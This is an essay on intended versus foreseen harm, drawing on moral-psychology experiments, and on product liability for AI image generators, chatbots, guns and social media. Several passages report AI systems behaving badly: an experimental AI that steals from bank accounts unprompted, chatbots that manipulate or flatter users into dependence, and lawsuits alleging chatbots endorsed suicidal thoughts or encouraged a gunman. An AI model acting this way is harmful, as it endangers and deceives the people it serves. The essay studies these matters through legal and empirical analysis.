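Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) wrote pairs of nearly identical stories for *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*. In one pair, a boxcar is rolling towards five people. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts it onto a side track, but the lever also drops a man off a footbridge into its path. Evan pulls a lever that drops the man in front of the boxcar so that his body will slow it down. Both save five people and kill one. Evan has nothing against the man, but his plan, unlike Dennis's, works only if the man is hit.

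The 332 volunteers rated each act online, on a scale where 1 meant forbidden, 4 permissible and 7 obligatory. On average, they rated Dennis's act half a point higher than Evan's. In all six pairs of this kind, they judged harm as a means to be worse than harm as a side effect. *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, by Ziano, Wang and colleagues, describes a similar 2002 finding by Royzman and Baron that people think better of an act if the harm is a by-product.

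People judge intended harm more severely than foreseen harm, but usually not by much. In five of the six pairs the gap was half a point or less, and the largest gap, in a story about burning, was 1.12 points. By comparison, the difference between doing harm and letting it happen reached 1.69 points in one story.

Only 32% of the volunteers' explanations for the means and side-effect pairs named a difference that could account for their ratings, compared with 81% for the pairs about acting and letting harm happen. In 22% of the explanations for the means and side-effect pairs, volunteers said they were unsure, and in 17% they denied that there was any moral difference. Cushman and Young (2011) later found that the distinction between means and side effects also affects judgements with no moral content, and that it seems to influence moral judgements through these non-moral ones. That suggests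 people first see a harm as more or less intended, and then judge it morally.

### Wrongness, blame and punishment

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, asked whether people treat permission and blame as separate questions. He independently varied whether a person believed she would cause harm, whether she wanted to, and whether the harm happened. In one story, Jenny is welding in a sculpture class. The versions differ in whether she thinks the heat will burn her partner's hand, whether she wants it to, and whether her partner lets go in time. Separate groups of 160 people rated how wrong her behaviour was, how permissible it was, how much blame she deserved and how much punishment. The table gives the share of the variation in ratings that each factor explained.

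| Judgement | Belief that harm would follow | Desire for harm | Whether harm happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Belief matters most in every row, which fits the foreseeability view's emphasis on what a maker expected. But people also gave weight to desire, which that view would ignore. The blame view describes ordinary opinion less well. If aims affected blame but not permissibility, desire would explain nothing in the second row, yet it explained more there than it did for blame. These percentages are not exact weights, because they depend on how strongly the stories varied each factor. Jenny also differs from A's seller, because she wants to burn someone and the seller may only want to be paid.

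Whether the harm happened had almost no effect on how wrong people judged an act to be, but it explained about a fifth of the variation in how much blame and punishment they assigned. Cushman compares two drunk drivers in Massachusetts who both lose control on an icy road. The driver who hits a tree can expect a $250 fine, while the driver who kills a girl faces at least two and a half years in prison.

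In another experiment, when someone tried to cause harm and failed, people blamed her less if the victim then suffered the same injury in some other way than if the victim escaped unhurt. By the same pattern, people would blame the incompetent seller, whose undressing app only returns the original photograph, less if his customer goes on to make the fake nude with generator B than if the customer gives up. It is hard to see what could justify that. Cushman explains the result as a competition between two processes, one in which people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, and another in which they start from an action and ask what the person had in mind. On his account, when people find a different cause for the harm, they blame the failed attacker less.

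### The chairman who did not care

People may judge what someone intended partly by looking at the harm that resulted. The best-known evidence comes from *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe, 2003). Knobe questioned 78 people in a Manhattan park, using two versions of a story. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, and the environment suffers. The other version replaces "harm" with "help" and is otherwise almost identical.

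Of the people who read about harm, 82% said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read about help, 23% said that he had helped it intentionally. His attitude to the environment is the same in both stories, so the difference seems to come from whether the side effect was good or bad. Philosophers call this the Knobe effect. In a second experiment, 42 people read about a lieutenant who doesn't care whether his soldiers live or die. The bad side effect was judged intentional by 77% of those who read about it, and the good one by 30%. Across the two experiments, people assigned an average of 4.8 points of blame out of 6 for the bad effects and 1.4 points of praise for the good ones.

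The result from 78 people in a park has held up well in larger samples. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, put the chairman story to a random sample of 2,295 people from the German population and found an even wider gap, at 90.5% against 7.5%. The gap was wider still among managers and about 20 points narrower among first-generation immigrants, though the researchers present these comparisons as exploratory.

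Rasouli Manesh did not find the effect in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, which gave 16 different stories to 416 Iranian university students. Only 26 students read each story, but a gap like the German one would be obvious even in groups that small, so the choice of stories or participants must matter a good deal. Two replications in *Valence of agents and recipients moderates the side-effect effect* (2021) also indicate that the effect varies with how good or bad the person acting and the person affected are.

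A's seller talks very much like the chairman, and B's maker might too if it leaves out the safeguards to save money. Most of the people Knobe surveyed in the park would probably say that both intentionally harmed the people in the photographs, although B's maker only foresaw the harm in the sense of "intentionally" that philosophers use.

### Companies and AI developers

Around 2000, the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave mock jurors stories about car companies that had decided against a safety improvement. The jurors tended to award heavier punitive damages when the company had first weighed the cost of the improvement against the lives it would save. A memo from B's maker comparing $90,000 of safeguards with 9,000 abusive images might well have the same effect. The memo would prove that the maker foresaw the harm, but punishing companies for writing such memos gives them a reason not to investigate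 the harm their products could cause.

An experiment on AI suggests that failing to find out about a danger may not protect a developer from blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 159 people about a multipurpose AI, used by millions, that hacked hundreds of bank accounts. In one version, a malicious user had ordered the hacking, and the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the user had asked only for money, the AI stole it without being told to, and the developer had not tested the AI enough to know of the danger. Participants rated blame from 0 to 100.

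| Who | User ordered the hacking, developer knew of the danger | User asked only for money, developer had not tested enough |
|---|---|---|
| User | 87.5 | 36.4 |
| Developer | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| AI system | 49.2 | 68.5 |

The developer who knew and the one who didn't received about the same blame, and the small difference between them was not statistically significant. The user's request also differed between the two versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge, and the malicious user may have drawn some blame away from the developer who knew. In the version with the malicious user, people blamed the user, who intended the theft, about ten points more than the developer, although they thought the developer was better able to foresee it. This is consistent with people assigning extra blame for intention, but they may also have blamed the user more for giving the order.

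People treat some of what an AI does as separate from its maker's actions. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault for unintended harms among the victim, the user, the company and the AI system. About 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one story. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally bear fault and asked jurors to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 cases where jurors had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the user or the victim instead of the company. Much of this shift came from scaling up the remaining shares in proportion, but in about a quarter of cases the user, the victim or both received more than a proportional share.

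In one of Nguyen and colleagues' stories, a fan uses several tools, including a general AI tool, to fake an influencer's voice crying that she has been kidnapped, and a scammer plays one of the recordings to her husband. Jurors put little fault on the AI company, but they had been told there was no evidence that the scammer used the recording made with its tool. The result therefore doesn't show how they would judge a company whose tool had certainly made the recording used in the scam. Nguyen and colleagues also cite earlier work by Valerie Hans, whose jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals but were also more suspicious of the injured people.

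The closest thing to evidence about design comes from research on chatbots that manipulate their users. In one scenario from *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a chatbot simulated authority, and 22 participants held the company responsible, 8 the model and 2 the user. Earlier research on manipulative websites found that people blame the company because such features are usually deliberate. But the 2025 study had no version in which the chatbot acquired the same behavior by accident, so we can't tell how much the deliberateness mattered.

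### An experiment on designed purpose

None of these experiments varied a product's designed purpose while keeping the harm the same. Carro and Lagnado used a multipurpose AI in every story and left other types of AI to future work.

The regretful seller, whose tool for clothing shops attracted only people who wanted to undress photographs, suggests how to do it. Participants would read one of three versions of his story, with the same software, the same income and the same 10,000 abusive images:

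1. The company built the tool to undress people and knows that customers use it for that.
2. The company built it for clothing shops, learned what customers were doing and kept selling.
3. The company built it for clothing shops and never learned what customers were doing.

Comparing the first two versions would isolate the effect of purpose, and comparing the last two would isolate the effect of knowledge. There is no fourth version because a company could hardly build a tool for undressing strangers without expecting customers to use it for that. As in Cushman's study, separate groups should rate permissibility, blame and punishment, and another group could rate how badly the images hurt the people in them.

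An experiment testing whether purpose shifts ratings would need around 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, which is close to the median of the six effects that Cushman and colleagues found for means and side effects. Groups of 80, like those in the bank-hacking experiment, would probably miss a shift that small.

A further complication is that the regretful seller may by now have the same aim as A's seller. In a stricter version of the experiment, both companies would sell their software to the same buyer, who knows how people use it and changes nothing. The buyer's aims and knowledge would then be identical in both cases, so if participants judged the buyer more harshly when the software had been built to undress people, the design history would have to be the cause.

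### Reading purpose into harm

Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, use the term "backwards inference" for reasoning from an outcome to what somebody had in mind. This is sometimes sensible, since if nearly everything a product makes is abusive, that is evidence about why its maker built it. But Knobe told his participants what the chairman cared about, and whether the side effect was good or bad still changed their answers.

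Philosophers disagree about why. Some think that the ordinary concept of acting intentionally is partly moral. Others, as Schmidt-Petri and colleagues explain, think that participants imagine further attitudes behind the chairman's remark. They also disagree about whether the participants are making a mistake. In the German sample, people who thought the harm intentional gave the chairman 5.3 points of blame out of 6, compared with 3.7 from those who didn't. This link with blame doesn't settle the matter, because either judgement could have come first.

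Applied to products, this means that condemning a harm can lead people to believe the product was designed for it, as well as the other way around. Someone appalled by B's 10,000 abusive images may call B a machine for abusing women, then cite that purpose as the reason its maker deserves punishment. This is an extrapolation, because Knobe asked whether the chairman acted intentionally, and people may call a harm intentional without thinking he was trying to cause it. An experiment could test the extrapolation by describing the founders' aims in full, varying only whether customers made fake nudes or harmless cartoons, and asking what the founders designed the tool for.

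One mock juror in the study by Nguyen and colleagues may have reasoned this way. The juror first gave an AI company 10% of the fault for leaking a manuscript. After learning that a company with at least 51% of the fault could have to pay the other defendant's share too, the juror raised the figure to exactly 51%. The juror explained the change by assuming that the company had led the user to believe the data would be safe, though the story contained no such assurance. Changes like this were rare, at 10 of 258 records, and some jurors who learned of no such threshold also changed their figures enough to cross the same percentages.

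### Why common opinion does not settle the question

Knobe warns that ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal" on what counts as intentional. The boxcar stories show why the same caution applies to moral judgements. In another version, Frank pushes the man off the footbridge with his hands. Volunteers rated this 1.07 points worse than Evan's use of the lever, more than twice the gap between Evan and Dennis. If a consistent pattern of answers were enough to justify a moral principle, touching a victim would matter more than intending the harm, at least in the footbridge cases. Volunteers could often identify contact as the reason for their ratings, but they were relatively unwilling to endorse it as morally relevant.

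Their trouble explaining the other distinction doesn't refute it either. A moral reaction can be sound even if the person having it can't defend it, just as people can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. A defender of double effect can treat the ratings as modest support, since they show that people other than philosophers have the reaction too. But the defender still needs an argument, beyond survey results, that the difference between Evan and Dennis matters morally and the difference between Evan and Frank doesn't.

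The experiments are more directly useful to anyone who has to establish a product's purpose. A company's early messages, code and training data usually predate the harm, so an assessor can study them without knowing what customers later did. If that assessor concludes that the company built its tool to undress people, disgust at the resulting images can't explain the conclusion.

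## Product liability when a product works as designed

A woman suing A's seller would also want to see the company's early messages, but proof of a bad purpose may not help her much if she sues in product liability. That branch of law covers defective products, and A does exactly what its buyers pay for.

### What counts as a defect

If one ladder leaves the factory with a cracked rung, a court can compare it with the maker's plans. A design defect is in the plans themselves, so every unit has it and the court needs another standard.

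Many American courts hold sellers strictly liable for defects of both kinds. The law firm Epstein Becker Green explains that under strict liability, an injured person must prove that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The best-known version of the rule is Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1965 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors whose summaries of state law many courts adopt. Section 402A covers products that are defective and "unreasonably dangerous", which the official comments define as more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect. Under this consumer-expectations test, good whiskey is not unreasonably dangerous, because everyone knows that whiskey makes people drunk, but whiskey contaminated with fusel oil is.

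Buyers often don't know how safe a design could be, so in Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), California's Supreme Court gave injured people another way to prove a defect. Ray Barker was standing in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader on sloping ground. When the loader seemed about to tip, he jumped off, and falling lumber hit him. The court held that a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, known as risk-utility, jurors consider how serious and how likely the danger is, whether a safer design is feasible, what it would cost, and what disadvantages it would have for buyers. Once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

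The Restatement (Third), published in 1998, makes design-defect claims harder to win because the injured person normally has to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. Under Section 2(b), a design is defective if such an alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.

A court can apply all of these tests without finding out what the maker wanted.

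### The two generators under the tests

This section assumes for now that a court would accept software as a product and a fake nude as the kind of injury product liability law covers, though both points are doubtful.

B without its safeguards is a fairly easy case. They would cost $10 for each abusive image they prevented, so B fails the risk-utility test if an abusive image does more than $10 of damage on average. If the filters refused 1% of innocent requests, and each refused picture was worth $1 to the customer, customers would lose $99,900 and the threshold would rise to about $21. If the filters refused half the innocent requests, it would rise to $565. A fake nude could easily do more damage than that to the person in it, so B might fail the test for omitting even very inaccurate filters.

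The safeguards would have spared 90% of the 10,000 people in B's abusive images, but perhaps nobody can tell which 90%. Civil courts normally require claimants to show only that something is more likely than not. Each person can show that the safeguards would probably have stopped her image, so all 10,000 could win, including the 1,000 whose images would have been made anyway. After B's maker installs the safeguards, the people in the remaining 1,000 images would probably lose because they have no better design to point to.

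A is harder to condemn. It passes the consumer-expectations test because it undresses people, as its buyers expect. It also seems to pass Section 2(b), because a version that didn't undress people would be a different product. Under Barker, the result depends on whether the customers' enjoyment counts as a benefit. A court would find only risks unless it counted that enjoyment, in which case it would have to weigh what customers pay for an image against the harm to the person in it. A would presumably still fail the test, but it is strange that the customers' enjoyment should have to be outweighed at all.

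Section 2(b) can go badly wrong by giving the better defence to the seller with the worse purpose. The regretful seller built his tool for clothing shops. He is liable because it has an obvious alternative design that produces only clothed pictures, at no loss to the shops. A's seller, who meant to undress people from the start, can reply that no alternative would serve his product's purpose.

### Products made to injure

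Long before AI, courts considered in lawsuits over shootings whether a product that works as designed can be defective. They have usually refused to find a gun defective when it fired where the shooter aimed it.

McCarthy v. Olin Corporation (1997) concerned the Black Talon, a hollow-point bullet that Olin had designed to wound more severely by opening on impact and exposing sharp edges. A gunman used it to kill six people on a Long Island commuter train in 1993. One survivor and relatives of other victims argued that the bullet was unreasonably dangerous. A federal appeals court, applying New York law, rejected the claim. It held that a product must have something wrong with it before a court weighs its risks against its utility, and that the Black Talon's risks came from its function rather than from a defect.

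Accidents are easier for the law to deal with. In Smith v. Bryco Arms (2001), New Mexico's Court of Appeals allowed a claim over a pistol that could still fire a chambered round with its magazine removed. A teenager had shot his friend with one, believing it was unloaded. A known safety device would have prevented this accident, but it would have made no difference if he had shot his friend on purpose.

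The main exception was Kelley v. R.G. Industries (1985). A robber shot Olen Kelley with a small, cheap revolver in the grocery store where he worked. Maryland's highest court agreed with other courts that ordinary handguns are not defective, and it refused to apply the risk-utility test because the gun had not malfunctioned. But it created a separate form of strict liability for "Saturday Night Specials", cheap handguns with short barrels, poor materials and poor accuracy. The court thought these guns were nearly useless for sport, police work or protection, that their chief use was crime, and that their makers knew or ought to know this. The ruling let innocent people sue the makers and sellers if criminals shot them with these guns.

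The court relied on the gun's features, on what people mainly did with such guns, and on what R.G. Industries must have known. It did not require proof that the company wanted robberies to happen. The same approach would clearly separate A from B, because abuse accounts for all of A's images and 0.1% of B's. It would treat the regretful seller like A's seller.

It worked less well for guns. A short barrel helps a robber hide a revolver, but it also helps a shopkeeper keep one under the counter, and a low price matters most to people who can't afford anything better. Under Miller's test, those other justifications count against inferring a criminal purpose from a cheap handgun's design, while A's features have no comparable justification.

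Maryland's legislature overturned Kelley in 1988. Its statute ended strict liability for criminal shootings and set up a board to list the handguns dealers could sell, using criteria such as concealability, accuracy, quality and usefulness for legitimate purposes. Voters kept the law in a referendum that November. The legislature had accepted much of the court's reasoning about which guns were objectionable, but it moved the decision from juries to a board that reviewed guns before they were sold.

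In 1983, before California's courts could act, the legislature took guns out of Barker's risk-utility test. Its statute provided that no gun was defective in design merely because its potential to injure outweighed its benefits. Ten years later, Gian Luigi Ferri killed eight people at 101 California Street in San Francisco, mainly with two semi-automatic pistols made by Navegar. Survivors and relatives sued for negligence, arguing that Navegar shouldn't have sold such a weapon to the public. They also pointed to advertising that praised its resistance to fingerprints. In Merrill v. Navegar (2001), California's Supreme Court ruled against them. It held that their claim was in substance a risk-utility argument, so the statute barred it. The advertising didn't help their case because they had no evidence that Ferri had relied on it.

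California repealed that statute in 2002, but Congress barred most suits over criminal shootings nationwide in 2005. The Supreme Court applied the federal law in 2025 in Smith & Wesson v. Mexico, which was about aiding crime, not product defects. Legislators in both Maryland and California stopped courts from treating a product made to injure as defective, so the gun cases don't prove that courts could never have done so.

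### Designs that nobody should sell

The Third Restatement acknowledges the gap in Section 2(b) in a comment on "manifestly unreasonable" designs. Some courts had suggested that a product can be so dangerous and of so little use that its maker should be liable even if no alternative design existed.

In the comment's illustration, a man gives his boss an exploding cigar at an office birthday party. It goes off as designed and sets the boss's beard on fire, burning his face. Even if no safer cigar would be as good a prank, a court that recognised this category could still find the design defective, on the ground that nobody should have marketed it. As in A's case, the buyer knows what the product does, the person it hurts didn't choose it, and the buyer wants the surprise or humiliation.

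In another of the comment's examples, a toy gun fires hard pellets. Whether it has a safer alternative depends on how the product is described. If it is described as a toy gun, one that fires ping-pong balls is a safer alternative. If it is described as a realistic pellet-firing toy gun, there is no alternative, because the feature that injures children is the one buyers value. A court could still hold the maker liable if it found this feature unacceptable in a toy.

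Under this reasoning, a seller can't avoid liability by renaming A a "photo editor". An editor that refuses to undress people is an obvious alternative design, so he would be liable under the ordinary rule. If he admits that A is an undressing tool, he needs to explain why its design isn't manifestly unreasonable.

The table applies each test to the two generators, assuming that the court treats them as products and recognises the harm.

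| Test | A | B without safeguards | B with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer expectations | Probably not defective | Probably not defective | Probably not defective |
| Risk-utility under Barker | Defective, unless the customers' enjoyment outweighs the harm | Defective | Probably not defective |
| Reasonable alternative design | Not defective if described as an undressing tool | Defective | Probably not defective |
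| Manifestly unreasonable design | Defective | Not defective | Not defective |

Few courts have used the category of manifestly unreasonable designs, so it fixes little in practice. New Jersey's legislature wrote a similar exception into its statute in 1987, but a judge must find clear and convincing evidence that the product is egregiously unsafe and has little or no usefulness. The judge must also find either that users can't be expected to know the risks or that the product could seriously injure someone other than the user. The second alternative matters for A because its users know what it does to other people.

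Even here, the product's designed purpose only partly explains why its maker is liable. A court condemns an exploding cigar because it is dangerous and useless, and it would be just as dangerous and useless if its maker had sincerely expected it to produce harmless smoke. The maker's purpose helps explain why no safer version would satisfy his customers.

Courts may never apply these tests to claims by the people in A's images. Section 402A covers physical harm, and American courts have often been reluctant to award damages for distress alone in product cases. A woman who loses sleep and avoids her colleagues because of a fake nude may have a much weaker product claim than the man with the burnt beard, although she may have other claims, such as invasion of privacy.

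### Foreseeable misuse

If makers were liable only for harm from intended uses, they could escape liability by defining those uses narrowly. The trial judge in Barker told jurors to ask whether the loader was unreasonably dangerous for its intended use, and they found for the maker. California's Supreme Court reversed the verdict partly because of that instruction, since a design must also be reasonably safe for uses the maker could foresee.

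Courts have extended the duty to warn well beyond a product's intended use. In Moran v. Fabergé (1975), a teenager poured cologne onto a lit candle to scent it, and the flames burned her friend. Fabergé had not intended the cologne to be used this way, but Maryland's highest court held that the company could be liable for failing to warn, because it was foreseeable that cologne would somehow come near a flame, even if this particular use was not.

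A maker may still be liable when somebody else's deliberate wrongdoing contributes to an injury. Thomas Price, an entertainer, was wearing an oversized caricature mask of George Bush at a Reno casino when a patron pushed him. The mask's weight injured his neck as he fell. He argued that the mask should have had a harness to support his head. In Price v. Blaine Kern Artista (1995), Nevada's Supreme Court sent the case back for trial because a jury could find it foreseeable that somebody would react violently to political satire.

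The mask and the handgun differ mainly in whether a safer design was possible. A harness would have protected Price from a push without spoiling the mask's comic effect, but no change could have protected Kelley from being shot while leaving the revolver able to fire. B is more like the mask, since most of the abuse is foreseeable and preventable. A's maker can't plead misuse, because the product has no other use.

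### Chatbots as products

Strict liability applies to products, and it has been unclear whether software is one. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* that courts long treated software as a service and decided most disputes about it under the user agreement. That began to change with Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become obsessed with chatbots on the company's app, Character A.I., and that the app's design was to blame.

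On 21 May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss the design-defect claim. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that she held the app was a product so far as the harm came from design faults, but not so far as it came from "ideas or expressions". Rinkerman's *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (2026) describes earlier decisions on both sides of this distinction. A Connecticut court dismissed a claim that the fighting game Mortal Kombat inspired a boy to stab someone, because the harm came from the game's expressive content. A Florida court accepted that Lyft's app was a product in a man's suit over a collision with a Lyft driver, because his complaint was about the app's design.

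The line between a product's design and its content is hard to draw for a system that generates its own replies. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects in the app. But every chatbot reply is possible only because of the chatbot's design, so this reasoning could turn almost any complaint about content into a complaint about design. It would certainly cover A, which is designed to produce one kind of image.

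Conway also let Garcia proceed against Google as a component maker. Under the rule she applied, a component maker can be liable if it takes a substantial part in building the component into a product and thereby makes the product defective. A company that supplies a general model could therefore be liable if it helps a customer turn that model into something dangerous.

Conway took Garcia's allegations as true because she was deciding whether the case could go forward. The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, with most terms undisclosed, so no court decided whether the app was defective.

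The largest group of similar claims is now in San Francisco. The Superior Court there coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as JCCP 5431 in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI released it without adequate testing. The group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central issue was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, and OpenAI describes it as a "software-based service".

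In California, what the families must prove depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, they must prove that OpenAI was careless. If it is a product, then under Barker they need only prove that its design caused the harm, and OpenAI must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The families might also use the consumer-expectations test. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the parents in Raine v. OpenAI argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. People who sign up for help with homework don't expect a chatbot to encourage them to die. A general system can therefore fail this test where A passes it, because A's buyers already know how dangerous it is.

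OpenAI may argue that the usual search for a safer design doesn't suit language models. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of its competitor Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers don't know precisely why a model produces the words it does. If no specific code caused the harmful reply, it may be hard to say what the designers should have changed.

This is probably a smaller obstacle than it looks, because nobody needs to explain every word of a reply to show that a different training method, a filter or a referral to a human would have made harmful replies rarer. Experts could run the original and altered systems on the same conversations and count the harmful replies. They would also have to measure how much the change makes replies worse for other users, such as novelists or people who want to talk about grief, just as the assessment of B's filters has to include innocent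 pictures.

Joshi v. OpenAI, filed in a Florida federal court in May 2026, concerns deliberate misuse of a general-purpose system. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave a gunman information and encouragement before a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. It also alleges that the chatbot lacked an adequate way to pass dangerous conversations to a human reviewer. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

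That argument is stronger against the claim that the company should have warned somebody about this gunman than against a design claim. A duty to warn would require the company to have known something about him. For a design claim, it may be enough that some users would foreseeably plan violence, just as Blaine Kern Artista didn't need to know which casino patron would push Price. A chatbot also differs from a mask because users tell it things. If a user describes a plan in detail, the company's computers hold the evidence, though people there may not have seen it.

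### Design for engagement

On 25 March 2026, jurors in Los Angeles found that negligence by Meta, which owns Instagram, and by Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers focused on design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay because federal law protects platforms from most claims over what users post. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jurors awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety.

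In the Los Angeles case, the jurors judged how carefully the companies behind Instagram and YouTube had behaved. They did not find that either platform was a defective product. The same court had held in 2023 that social media platforms are not products under product liability law, but it let negligence claims go ahead, as McWaters and Stubblefield point out. Epstein Becker Green describes the verdict as an application of product liability logic, which is true of its attention to design features.

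In June, the judge refused to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported YouTube's appeal the same month. A second Los Angeles trial, over two teenagers' depression, anxiety and eating disorders, ended without a verdict. Meta, TikTok and YouTube settled before it began, and Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported on 2 November that Snap, the last defendant, had settled too.

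These products are quite unlike A, though people often describe them as designed to harm. Companies use infinite scroll to keep people looking at a screen because they sell advertising, and they gain nothing from a user's depression as such. Meta would have no reason to reverse an update that ended the depression without changing viewing time, whereas A's seller would immediately restore the undressing feature if an update removed it.

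Compulsive use is a more difficult case. If an update halved the time that teenagers spent scrolling after midnight, the company might well try to recover that time. If being unable to stop is itself a harm, as K.G.M.'s lawyers argued, then the harm is very close to the design's purpose. The company could answer that it wants people to enjoy the app, not to lose control, but this raises the problem of closeness again, and a company that measures only hours cannot distinguish enjoyment from loss of control.

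Plaintiffs have made similar claims about chatbots. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for promising safety that they say its products lacked. They also cite the models' sycophancy, or habit of flattering and agreeing with users, as evidence that the company was trying to make users dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A lawyer involved in the San Francisco cases called the design decisions "deliberate" and the companies "reckless". A company can choose a feature deliberately and be reckless about the harm it does without anyone wanting a user to die.

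Negligence law doesn't require jurors to decide how close the harm was to the defendant's aim. Punitive damages do depend on the defendant's state of mind, and a California jury must find malice, oppression or fraud before awarding them. But under California law, malice includes both intent to injure and despicable conduct in willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. A company that knowingly ignores a harm can therefore face the same kind of punishment as one that aims at it. That rule is closer to the foreseeability view than to the intrinsic view.

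### The European directive

The European Union has settled by legislation much of what American courts are still arguing about. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product, including software used over the internet. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It generally excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity.

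Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that European or national law requires. This resembles the consumer-expectations test, except that the standard is what the public at large may expect, whatever a particular buyer wants. A's subscribers expect it to undress people, but the public at large, which includes the people in the photographs, is entitled to expect it not to. No one has to prove that a safer alternative existed, although a court may well consider one.

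Under the directive, courts must consider how the maker presents the product, its reasonably foreseeable use, and the needs of the group it is intended for. If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, courts must also consider any failure to do so. The directive has no matching provision for a product whose purpose is to cause damage. Its drafters may have thought the general standard would cover such a product, or may not have had one in mind.

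The directive's rules on damage help people shown in fake nudes only in some cases. They cover medically recognised damage to psychological health, so a woman who develops diagnosed depression after seeing a fake nude of herself may have a claim. Under the recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, a privacy infringement alone does not create liability, so if she is humiliated but not ill, she will need to rely on another law.

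Misuse remains the hardest question for B. According to the recitals, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children. Undressing a colleague in a photograph is foreseeable, as B's own records prove, but it is deliberate. B's maker could argue that such abuse is unreasonable and so falls outside the rule. The injured woman could reply that the public is entitled to expect an image tool to have filters that its maker knows how to build. She could add that, under the directive, somebody else's wrongdoing doesn't reduce a maker's liability for harm that a defect also helped to cause. The Court of Justice may eventually have to choose between these arguments. A's seller could not argue misuse, because a customer who undresses a colleague with A is using it as intended.

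## Liability for supplying things that others misuse

A customer who uses generator A or B to make a fake nude image of a colleague has wronged her, but she may prefer to sue the company that supplied the tool, since it is easier to find and can afford to pay. In a design-defect case, the court would ask whether the product was too dangerous. American courts can also hold one party liable for a wrong that another committed, which is called secondary liability. In these cases, they mainly ask whether the supplier intended the misuse.

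Courts have addressed suppliers' liability for misuse most fully in copyright cases, because suing one company is much easier than suing everyone who uses its product to copy songs.

### Video recorders and file sharing

The law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, traces the rules to a 1911 Supreme Court case about a silent film. The Kalem Company had filmed scenes from the novel *Ben Hur* without permission and sold the film to distributors, and theatres showed it to paying audiences. The Court held Kalem liable for those showings because it had advertised the film for that use. The justices contrasted Kalem with a liquor seller who merely knows or suspects that a buyer will break the law.

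In Sony v. Universal City Studios (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because people used it to copy television broadcasts. An appeals court ruled for the studios, partly because it thought illegal copying was the machine's main or most conspicuous use. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four. Borrowing from patent law, it held that a company may sell copying equipment that is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Recording a programme to watch later was one such use. Some broadcasters didn't object to it, and the children's television host Fred Rogers testified that he was glad families could record his show. Under this test, Sony didn't have to prove that most of its customers obeyed the law.

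Twenty years later, Grokster and StreamCast were giving away software that people used mainly to swap music and films illegally. An appeals court ruled that the software's lawful uses protected both companies. In MGM v. Grokster (2005), the Supreme Court disagreed. It explained that when a product has lawful uses, a court can't presume bad intent from the product alone, but those uses don't excuse a company if there is other evidence of its intent. A company is liable for inducement if its words or actions show that it distributes a product to promote illegal copying.

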